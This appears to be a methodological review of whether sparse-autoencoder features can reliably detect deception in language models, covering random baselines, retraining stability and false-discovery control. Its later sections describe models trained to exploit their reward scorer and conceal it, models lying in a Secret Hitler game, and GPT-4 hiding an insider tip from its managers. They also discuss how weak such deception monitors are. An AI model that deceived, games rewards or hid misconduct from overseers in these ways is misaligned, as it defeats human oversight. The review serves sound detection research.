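The BERT demonstration involves both estimation error and a mismatch, because a probe that can predict sentiment from the activations doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. Statistical corrections deal with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks catch many mismatches. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem because more data of the same kind does not solve it. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Switching off either unit leaves the output unchanged,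 so the other unit seems enough to explain it. Showing that both units matter takes a different experiment, such as forcing A to 1 when the input is 0.

### Dictionaries trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, carried out the random-model test on SAEs. They used the Pythia family of models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained dictionaries on each model and on several altered versions of it:

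- the model as it was before any training
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a word never looked the same twice

They sampled 100 features from each dictionary. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in new snippets. If labels reflect what a model has learned, these judgments should score much lower for the random versions.

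In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart in the smallest model. Measures of how well the SAE rebuilt the activations were also often similar for the two versions. A good label score therefore shows that a feature fires on something describable, which can happen even in a network that has learned nothing.

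Heap and colleagues report a feature in a fully randomised model that fires on the letters "Stark" in Starkville, in a company called Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. Its label describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A safety researcher searching these labels for signs of power-seeking could easily pick out this feature.

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Let *p_t* be the share of a feature's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token *t*. The entropy of this distribution is

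$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and grows as the feature's activity spreads over different tokens. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in randomised models. A typical feature in a randomised model fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches or running shoes.

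Only the trained models had features that spread over many tokens and also had accurate labels. High entropy alone is not enough, since the noise control had high entropy throughout and its features made no sense. This suggests checking whether a candidate deception feature fires on lies with no vocabulary in common. A random network could produce a feature that fires on "deceive" and "deceived", but probably not one that passes this check.

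Why do random networks give such tidy features at all? One explanation is that the text is already organised in the way SAEs look for. Suppose the input **x** is a sum of a few active concepts, so that **x** = D**z** plus noise, where **z** is mostly zeros and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + \text{noise}$$

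The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active, and an SAE can find them again. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can make data look sparser than it was. They leave open whether this added sparsity matters more than the sparsity already in the data. They also mention a contrary result from chess, where Karvonen and colleagues got much better features from trained models than from random ones. A random network has less structure to pass on from a chessboard, because no single symbol on the board stands for a knight fork, whereas in text a word like "serendipitous" is itself a rare token.

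A random network still passes on its input, so some of its features will legitimately respond to words about lying. Those features would be acceptable evidence for the modest claim that a feature fires on text about deception. But a random network can't deceive anyone, so this control has little bearing on the claim that a feature fires when the model itself deceives.

### Artificial data with a known answer

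The reverse test is to create features and see whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on their artificial data, which had 3,200 known directions. Three of the four SAE designs missed over 90% of them. TopK, Gao and colleagues' design with a fixed number of active features per token, did best and recovered 43%.

Those figures come from the more realistic of two settings. In the simpler one, every direction was equally likely to be active, with about 20 active in each sample. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right target for how many should be active per sample. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch instead of in each sample, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. It still explained about 67% of the variance, enough that most people would think it had learned a reasonable dictionary.

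In the realistic setting, the SAEs found mostly the common directions. The most common were active in about 1 sample in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. If each design found the most common directions first and then stopped, the three weaker designs would have missed every direction active in fewer than about 1 sample in 35, and TopK would have missed those active in fewer than about 1 in 1,100. These cut-offs won't apply to real dictionaries, which are far larger and contain many features that fire more rarely than that. But the bias towards common directions may well apply, and it matters because serious deception is presumably rare in the text used to train an SAE.

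The artificial directions were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a public benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. It lost this advantage on a real language model, where dictionaries with random parts scored about as well as a fully trained TopK one. So we can't assume the TopK design makes a dictionary complete.

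### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test for real models. They trained SAEs on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while holding some of each SAE's weights at random values. If the usual tests measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, these SAEs should score much worse than fully trained ones.

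They used three baselines. The first freezes the features' directions at their random starting values, so the SAE learns only when to activate each feature. The second lets each direction move, but requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The third keeps the encoder random, so the SAE learns each feature's direction and threshold but not which patterns activate it. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma's twelfth layer.

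| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Near-random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best baseline scored 0.87 on label quality, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they pick the best baseline separately for each test, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. In an appendix, they compare trained SAEs with the baselines 30 times on each test. The trained SAEs are significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Training clearly helps, though often less than one would hope.

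The probing result is the most relevant to a search for deception because it uses the simplest method of looking for a deception feature. For each concept, such as a profession or the sentiment of a product review, the test picks the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then measures how well that feature alone predicts the concept. Guessing would score 0.50. Across the three model layers and two SAE designs in the appendix, the best baseline's margin over guessing was between 75% and 99% of the trained dictionary's. Taking the best of several noisy scores inflates the baseline result slightly, but not enough to change the conclusion.

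Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to size, since some of tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance (the look-elsewhere effect). But chance may not explain all of it. These baselines take a trained model's activity as input, which contains plenty of information about sentiment, and a random mixture of that activity can retain some of it. Such a feature would pass a correction for the number of features and keep matching sentiment on new examples, without representing any particular concept.

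The editing test is less informative than it looks. It uses the dictionary to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, and averages the scores for the two goals. An edit that does nothing fails at the first and succeeds at the second, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama, a baseline that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained dictionary. On Gemma's nineteenth layer, every score was between 0.49 and 0.51. These close results are little evidence about features of any kind, and only Gemma's twelfth layer gives a real comparison.

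The near-random baseline also has a lot of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far more than the similarity of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the random starting directions have essentially no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept, but a feature doesn't need to be that close to be useful. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting value to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a concept, the scores fell to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, not far below the trained dictionary.

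### Training the dictionary again

To help check whether a feature is an artifact of one training run, researchers can train the SAE again from different random starting weights, known as a different seed, and look for the same feature.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the data and its order unchanged. They paired features across two dictionaries, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in only one run.

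Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, and longer training increased that proportion. Older ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries use the ReLU design but are much larger than the ones compared here, with about 1 million to 34 million features, so we can't predict how many of their features would reappear if they were retrained.

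A feature can have a good label and still not appear in the other dictionary. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary fired on fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's activity and shouldn't be read as a list of the features the model uses.

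Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the dictionaries were smaller and features needed only a similar decoder direction to count as a match.

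Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, fired less often and tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and 11% of the stable features' labels. Removing a set of stable features also damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

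As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise, but each run divided that region differently. If deception were stored in such a region, a dictionary could capture it without containing any single feature that could accurately be labeled "deception".

One extra training run would correctly sort most candidate deception features into stable and unstable, if larger dictionaries show the same split. A feature that returns in at least 95% of runs has at most a 5% chance of being absent from one new dictionary, and a feature that returns in at most 5% of runs has at most a 5% chance of appearing in it. But a feature that returns can still have the wrong label. A feature for fiction would probably return every time, and would still accidentally match a set of lies taken from novels.

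More training data also changes which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. It used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose.

| Training data | BatchTopK features shared with the reference | ReLU features shared with the reference |
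|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million tokens | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million tokens | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 or 50 million tokens, many of the standard test scores were already close to the reference dictionary's, so a researcher looking only at the scores could think the dictionary had settled when most of its features had not. For example, a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, was paired with a feature in the reference dictionary that fired on mathematical expressions and code.

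The percentages may even be too high. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give have the same position number in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights would probably share fewer features.

### Weak tests and individual features

These experiments mainly test the tests themselves, not individual features. Suppose 70% of features in trained dictionaries have a label score above some threshold, and 65% of those from random models do. A deception feature's passing the threshold would then raise the odds that it reflects training by a factor of only 70/65, or about 1.08. Passing therefore provides nearly no evidence for the feature, though it isn't evidence against it.

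Heap and colleagues write that their result does not imply that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to answering the concern that some features do not reappear when an SAE is retrained, since they found that those features are mostly unimportant.

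Another possible defence is that a feature that helps people predict or control a model is useful, whatever a random baseline scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts usefulness as a goal but points out that a test of usefulness needs a baseline too. If a random direction steers the model just as well, the feature's label has added nothing. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. Much of the search for safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet was exploratory, and its authors claimed little more than that.

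A researcher can test a single feature by comparing it directly with random models. They would randomise the model 20 times, train a dictionary on each copy, run the same search with the same examples and record the best match each time. If the original feature beat all 20, the p-value would be 1 in 21, or 4.8%. This already accounts for the size of the dictionary, because each of the 20 scores is the best from a complete search. Training 20 extra dictionaries with millions of features would take a lot of compute, but a smaller model and dictionary would be enough to find out how often a search for deception succeeds in a network that has learned nothing.

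## Formal error control applied to dictionary features

Training 20 extra dictionaries to test one feature takes a lot of compute. Statisticians have procedures that use less compute to limit the share of false discoveries in a long list, and since 2025 several researchers have applied them to sparse-autoencoder features. Most of these procedures need only labelled examples and the features' activations on them.

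### Benjamini–Hochberg, step by step

Bonferroni's threshold stays the same whether one feature passes or a thousand do. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure relaxes the threshold as more features pass:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the *m* features and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose *q*, the false discovery rate you are willing to accept.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value satisfies the condition below, and report the *k* features with the smallest p-values.

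$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

With 12 million features and a 10% false discovery rate, a list of 100 discoveries needs p-values below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. About 10 null features would pass that threshold by chance, which is 10% of the list.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, or if they depend on one another in a particular positive way, as *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) explains. Under other kinds of dependence, the true rate can exceed the target by a factor of up to about the logarithm of the number of tests, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). For 12 million tests the factor is about 17, so a 10% target would guarantee nothing in the worst case. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version removes this risk by dividing the threshold by that factor:

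$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{q}{1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{m}}$$

| Features reported, out of 12 million | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold at 10% | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ (5.6 sigma) | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ (6.1 sigma) |
| 100 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ (4.8 sigma) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ (5.3 sigma) |
| 1,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ (4.3 sigma) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ (4.9 sigma) |

Features that split from one broader feature tend to fire together, which is closer to the harmless kind of dependence. But in a TopK dictionary, only a fixed number of features can be active on each token, so some will be negatively related. The safer version raises the detection threshold by only about half a sigma, which seems reasonable when nobody has measured the dependence.

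Neither version helps much if the dictionary contains only one deception feature. When the list of discoveries has one feature, Benjamini–Hochberg uses the same threshold as Bonferroni at the same rate.

A more serious problem is that the false discovery rate applies to the whole list, not to any part of it. Suppose the deceptive passages in a search are longer and more conversational than the honest ones, and that 990 features respond to those differences but none respond to deception. At a 10% rate, the procedure will report about 1,100 features, about 110 of them by chance. A researcher who then crosses out the features obviously about length or conversation will be left with the 110 false ones. Searching a corrected list for labels that mention lying can have the same effect.

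*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) offers an alternative procedure for social scientists who search dictionary features for patterns in surveys and other texts. It limits the probability of making *k* or more false discoveries, so a team might accept a 5% chance of three or more. It uses resampling to account for the dependence between features instead of assuming the worst case. Carlson designed it for a few hundred or thousand texts and tens of thousands of features, which is close to the scale of many deception searches. Carlson also suggests that researchers register their choice of dictionary beforehand, so they can't try several and report the best.

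Formal error control can be a routine step in work on protein models. In *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) looked for features that fire more often on proteins with a known function than on a comparison set. They marked a false-discovery threshold of 1 in 1,000 across all 16,384 features and a minimum effect size of a doubling in the odds of firing. Many of the top features matched sequence patterns that biologists already knew, but someone searching for deception has no such list of known patterns to check against.

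### When thousands of features pass

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, applied Benjamini–Hochberg to a safety-related search. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, 400 medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. They compared the average activations of 16,384 features on hazardous and harmless cases. At a 5% false discovery rate, 3,695 features passed, almost a quarter of the dictionary. Fewer than 200 of these should have passed by chance.

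Setting the 20 strongest features to their typical levels on hazards the model had caught changed none of its verdicts on the hazardous cases. Adjusting random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak.

The source of the examples is also a confound. A physician wrote half the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients. The physician's cases contained 132 hazards and the patients' messages only 12. A feature that fired on every case the physician wrote and on no patient's message would separate hazardous from harmless cases at 12.5 sigma without responding to danger. As Basu and colleagues describe the test, it pooled both sources, so we can't tell how many of the 3,695 features respond to medical risk and how many to a doctor's prose. Running the test separately within each source would help, although 12 hazards is a small sample for the patients'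 messages.

The dictionary itself may partly explain the large number. Basu and colleagues trained it on only 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 features were active on each token. With so many features active at once, many will respond a little to almost any difference between two groups of texts.

Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) prove in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* that more data makes this problem worse. With a large enough sample, every feature that responds even weakly to the effect under study passes a Bonferroni correction, so the researcher gets a long list with many features reflecting the same effect.

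Mencattini and colleagues propose Neural Effect Search, which selects features one at a time. It tests every feature with a Bonferroni correction and keeps only the one with the largest effect. It then adjusts the remaining features for that one and tests them again, repeating until no more pass. They tried the method on photographs of faces, where they knew which two attributes differed between the groups. As the sample grew, ordinary tests found the right features but also more and more related ones, with or without correction. Neural Effect Search largely avoided these extra features.

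They also applied the method to 44 videos of ants, some of which had been exposed to a test substance. They left out the Bonferroni correction because there were so few videos. The search returned two of the 4,608 features. One responded to grooming, which earlier studies had found the substance affects. The other responded to a coloured mark in the background that happened to appear more often with one treatment than the other. The method had removed the repeats, but a biologist was still needed to recognise that the second feature reflected the background.

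### A feature for the wrong keys

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, give an unusually clear example of a confound that passes a strict correction. They tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts. They looked for features that differed between failures and successes, using Holm's correction, which controls the family-wise error rate as Bonferroni does but is slightly less strict. Of 24,576 features, 146 passed.

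The strongest feature was about 56 times more active on failures than on successes, and its label concerned encryption and security keys. The difference arose because "the keys" was one of the eight objects that people handed over in the prompts, and GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned keys but on only 19 of the other 255. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed those 45 prompts and repeated the search, only five features passed. Some of that drop is due to having only 19 failures left to analyse, but most of the features on the original list probably passed because of the word "keys".

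The researchers then drew new sets of prompts. GPT-2 failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts in every set, but the encryption feature ranked first in only one of the five sets, counting the original. Switching the feature off did not reduce the failures. The search led them to a real weakness in the model, but the top feature's label would have been a misleading description of it.

### Knockoffs

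The procedures so far test each feature by itself. Knockoffs test whether a feature provides information about the concept that the other features don't. *Panning for Gold* (2016) describes the general version, called Model-X knockoffs.

For each feature, the researcher generates a fake twin, which is an artificial set of activations made without looking at the labels. The twins must be related to one another and to the other features just as the originals are. More precisely, swapping any set of features with their twins must leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged. The researcher then trains one classifier on the features and twins together and compares the weights it gives them. If β is the weight on a feature and β̃ the weight on its twin, the feature's score is

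$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A null feature is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features that score below −*t* is therefore an estimate of how many null features score above *t*. Kepler's astronomers used the same idea when they turned their data upside down and counted the transits they still found. The threshold is the smallest *t* that satisfies

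$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews to find features that help tell positive sentences from negative ones. Enkhbayar tested the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in a dictionary for one layer of Pythia-70M. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, which implies that at most 11 scored below −0.158.

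Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry real information about sentiment and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% does not follow, because informative features can also fail the knockoff test. If two features always fire together, neither adds information once the classifier has the other, so both may fail. Any of the eleven San Francisco features in the larger Claude dictionary might fail a knockoff test for San Francisco because the other ten carry the same information.

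The test seems to have missed some real features. Null features should split evenly between positive and negative scores, but 332 of the 512 scores were positive and at most 180 were negative. This excess implies that roughly 150 features carry information about sentiment, whereas only about 116 of the 129 selected features should be genuine at a 10% false discovery rate. Negative scores are expected from features unrelated to sentiment, because the method depends on null features scoring negative half the time. Enkhbayar nevertheless describes the features with the most negative scores as actively misleading.

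The selected features' average score was 5.4 times the typical size of the rejected features' scores, but this result is also weaker than it sounds. Enkhbayar selected the features for their high scores, so some gap was inevitable. Selecting the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

A deeper problem is that the twins don't behave like real features. Enkhbayar generated them by adding normally distributed noise to combinations of the original activations (a Gaussian construction), but a feature's activation is never negative and is usually exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of the sentences, while its twin would almost never be exactly zero. The two are therefore easy to tell apart, which violates the swapping condition that the 10% guarantee depends on. The true rate could be higher or lower than 10%, and the only way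 to find out would be to test the procedure on artificial labels where the right answer is known.

Testing only the 512 most active features is also a poor fit for a safety search. It doesn't bias the error rate, because the choice ignores the labels, but it drops 98% of the dictionary. A feature that fires only on rare acts of deception would have a very low average activation and would be among the first removed. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important features. The method needs some such filter because it has to estimate how every pair of features is related, which takes more examples than features to do reliably. A dictionary of 12 million features would have about 70 trillion pairs.

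Knockoffs are unsuited to finding a few features, even with a perfect set of twins. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the ratio can't fall to 10% unless at least 10 features pass, or to 5% unless at least 20 do. If a dictionary has four deception features, the procedure will return either nothing or a list that includes other features.

### Evidence as a bet

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the results look convincing. This invalidates an ordinary p-value, because each look is another chance for luck to produce a low one. E-values avoid this problem. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) defines an e-value as a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null.

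An e-value is easiest to understand as the winnings from a fair bet. Suppose someone starts with £1 and bets half their money on heads before each toss of a coin. Heads multiplies their money by 1.5 and tails by 0.5, so if the coin is fair, they break even on average. Nine heads in ten tosses would leave them with 1.5⁹ × 0.5, or about £19. With a fair coin, the probability of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long they play, so the evidence is valid whenever they choose to stop.

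The version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values is called e-BH. With *K* features and a target rate α, it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

It then reports the top *k* features. At a 10% rate, calling one coin out of 20 loaded would require an e-value of at least 200, so the coin with £19 falls well short.

The procedure works for any dependence between features, and the proof takes one line. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) presents it in roughly this form. If the procedure reports *R* features, each of them has an e-value of at least *K*/(α*R*), so α*R* times its e-value, divided by *K*, is at least 1. Therefore

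$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{i\,\text{null}} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{i \text{ reported}\}}{R}\right] \le \sum_{i\,\text{null}} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\alpha\, e_i}{K}\right] \le \alpha$$

The last step requires only that each null feature's e-value average at most 1. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated, so the step still holds when features come in groups of eleven.

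This generality makes e-BH conservative. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that its false discovery rate is often far below the target, so it misses real effects. In a dictionary of 12 million features, a single discovery at a 10% false discovery rate requires an e-value of 120 million. If a feature is more active on the deceptive version of every pair of texts, and the researcher bets half the money on each pair, reaching that e-value takes 46 pairs. An ordinary p-value would require only 27 pairs at the same rate, provided the researcher had fixed the number of pairs beforehand.

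Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applied e-BH to features of GPT-2 small on the task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, choosing which of two people receives an object. Khera bet on what happens when a feature is switched off, which tested whether the model needs the feature, not just whether the feature is active. Six of 89 candidates passed at a 5% false discovery rate, which required each to have an e-value of at least about 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in 10 runs.

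Khera also tried knockoffs with a Gaussian fit on the same data, and they selected no features, perhaps because Gaussian knockoffs match sparse activations poorly. But if Khera used Enkhbayar's threshold rule and 5% rate, knockoffs could not have selected only six features, because under that rule the smallest possible selection is 20. So the comparison doesn't show that the six features are false discoveries.

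The guarantee covers only the 89 candidates, not the larger dictionary they came from. If a search used the same prompts to choose its candidates and to test them, the e-values would no longer average 1 under the null. Testing all 24,576 features of a dictionary like the one Moghadasi and Ghaderi used would avoid this problem, but six discoveries would then need e-values of about 82,000 each. For deception, choosing candidates on one set of examples and testing them on another might be more practical.

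Stopping early is most useful when each test takes a lot of compute, such as when a researcher has to rerun a large model for each feature. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses similar bets to put limits on the results of other intervention experiments. The bets needed 10 to 30 times less data than a simpler method that also allows early stopping.

Corrections applied to activations cannot show that a feature affects what the model does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that measurements of activations and outputs on ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine the effect of changing a feature. In their experiments, features selected with Benjamini–Hochberg often had much smaller effects than their statistical association with the output implied.

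### Forty-three features for concealment

An independent researcher's analysis comes closer than the others to a corrected search for deception. It examined an open model based on Llama 3.3 70B. The model exploits flaws in the system that scores its answers during training, and Anthropic and its collaborators trained it to conceal this when asked.

The researcher used 3,573 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, but one conceals the objective and the other confesses it. For each answer, the researcher averaged the model's activations at layer 50, passed the result through a public dictionary of 65,536 features, and compared the two groups with t-tests. Forty-three features passed a Bonferroni threshold of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷.

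If the p-values are accurate, luck should produce about one false discovery in every 20 searches of this kind, so it can't explain 43 discoveries. The exact number is less certain, because one of the five examples in the write-up has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold. The write-up also describes all 43 features as more active during concealment, but the published code counts features that differ in either direction. These slips don't affect the strongest features, one of which has a p-value of 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

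Because the sample is large, with 3,573 answers of each kind, that p-value corresponds to a difference of only about 0.27 standard deviations. If activations followed a normal distribution, this feature would be more active on the concealing answer in about 58% of random pairs. The figure for OpenAI's toxic persona feature is 96%, on an easier task. A monitor that relied on the concealment feature would be wrong nearly as often as it was right.

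The feature also probably doesn't track concealment. The answers that activate it most contain phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to". Another of the 43 is most active on answers that begin by praising the question. Both are common ways of avoiding a question, which helps explain why they occur more often in answers that hide something. But honest answers contain them too, and a model could conceal its objective without using either.

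The researcher ran the same answers through the original Llama model, which had no concealment training, to see how much of the result came from the words alone. For four of the features, the table shows how much higher the average activation was on concealing answers than on confessions.

| Feature | Text that activates it | Model trained to conceal | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6725 | Stock phrases about being an AI | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
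| 53054 | Praise for the question | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 33404 | Not described | 0.0168 | About 0 |
| 57634 (did not pass Bonferroni) | Not described | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

The original model had nothing to conceal, so any difference it shows must come from the text. Wording therefore accounts for half of the difference in the praise feature. In feature 57634, the difference was larger in the original model than after the training. Feature 33404 is the most interesting of the four because its difference appears only after the training.

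Even so, a feature changed by training does not necessarily represent concealment. Training a model to give evasive answers also teaches it to use certain phrases, and it may come to represent those phrases more strongly. This is more likely here because the answers in the analysis appear to come from the dataset used to train the model to conceal. A further control does show that the concealment features don't just mark whatever the model was trained to prefer. They showed no difference between the two kinds of answer in a second dataset, which was about exploiting the scoring system and not about hiding the exploitation.

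The researcher reports that the result also held on separately released versions of the data. This is further evidence that the result wasn't luck, but if the concealing answers in each version share the same stock phrases, a feature for those phrases would replicate just as well.

The published code gives the model each answer as text, without the question, so the model was not concealing anything during the measurements. The test is closer to measuring whether a feature fires on evasive writing than whether it fires when the model evades. When the researcher included the whole conversation, the difference disappeared. The features may respond to the answers only when the model reads them in isolation. Averaging could also explain the result, because each average then included the prompt and earlier turns, which were the same for both answers.

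A repeat of the experiment could separate these explanations by giving the model the full conversation but averaging over only the answer. It would also need honest answers that use the stock phrases, and concealing answers that avoid them, to separate concealment from wording.

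## Do the features fire on new examples of deception

A feature that passes a statistical correction has matched one set of examples better than chance would explain. To detect lies with it, researchers also need to know how well it works on lies that weren't used to select it. They have run few such tests on deception features, and the results so far are mostly discouraging.

### The winner's curse

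Researchers can't measure how good a feature is on the same examples they used to select it, because they chose it partly for its luck on those examples. Suppose 1,000 features each classify 70% of passages correctly, and a researcher scores all of them on the same 50 passages. A typical feature will get about 35 right, but if the features' errors are independent, the best one will get about 45 right by luck. The researcher would then report 90% accuracy for a feature that will classify only about 70% of new passages correctly.

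Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Using more examples reduces the effect, so with 500 passages instead of 50, the best of the 1,000 features would score about 77%. The effect is worse in larger searches. In a search of 12 million features, the 65 or so unrelated to deception that might perfectly separate 10 deceptive passages from 10 honest ones would do no better than chance on new passages.

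The remedy is to set some examples aside before the search and use them only once. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out that a researcher who tries many dictionaries and reports the one with the best test score has used the test data for selection, so the reported score is again biased upward.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A team with only a handful of confirmed lies may be reluctant to hold any back for testing. But Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that honest examples can partly make up for a shortage of dishonest ones. When they had 1 to 10 dishonest answers, probes trained on those plus 340 honest answers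 worked better on average than probes trained on equal numbers of each. A team could therefore train on a few of its lies and many honest answers, and save the other lies for the test.

### Silent features in a lying game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features with deception labels fire when a model lies. In its adaptation of the party game Secret Hitler, the model plays the secret leader of a minority faction, who wins by being elected president. The model receives a transcript of five invented rounds, and in the sixth the other players ask directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models lied at least once, although most were tested only a few times.

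For the feature test, the researchers used a public dictionary of about 16,000 features for one of Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched the feature labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation" and report on five features by name.

| Feature | Label | Activity during the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Silent in most examples |
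| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Silent in most examples |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Silent in most examples |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Silent in most examples |

The last four features also did not fire on selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of an insider tip from its managers.

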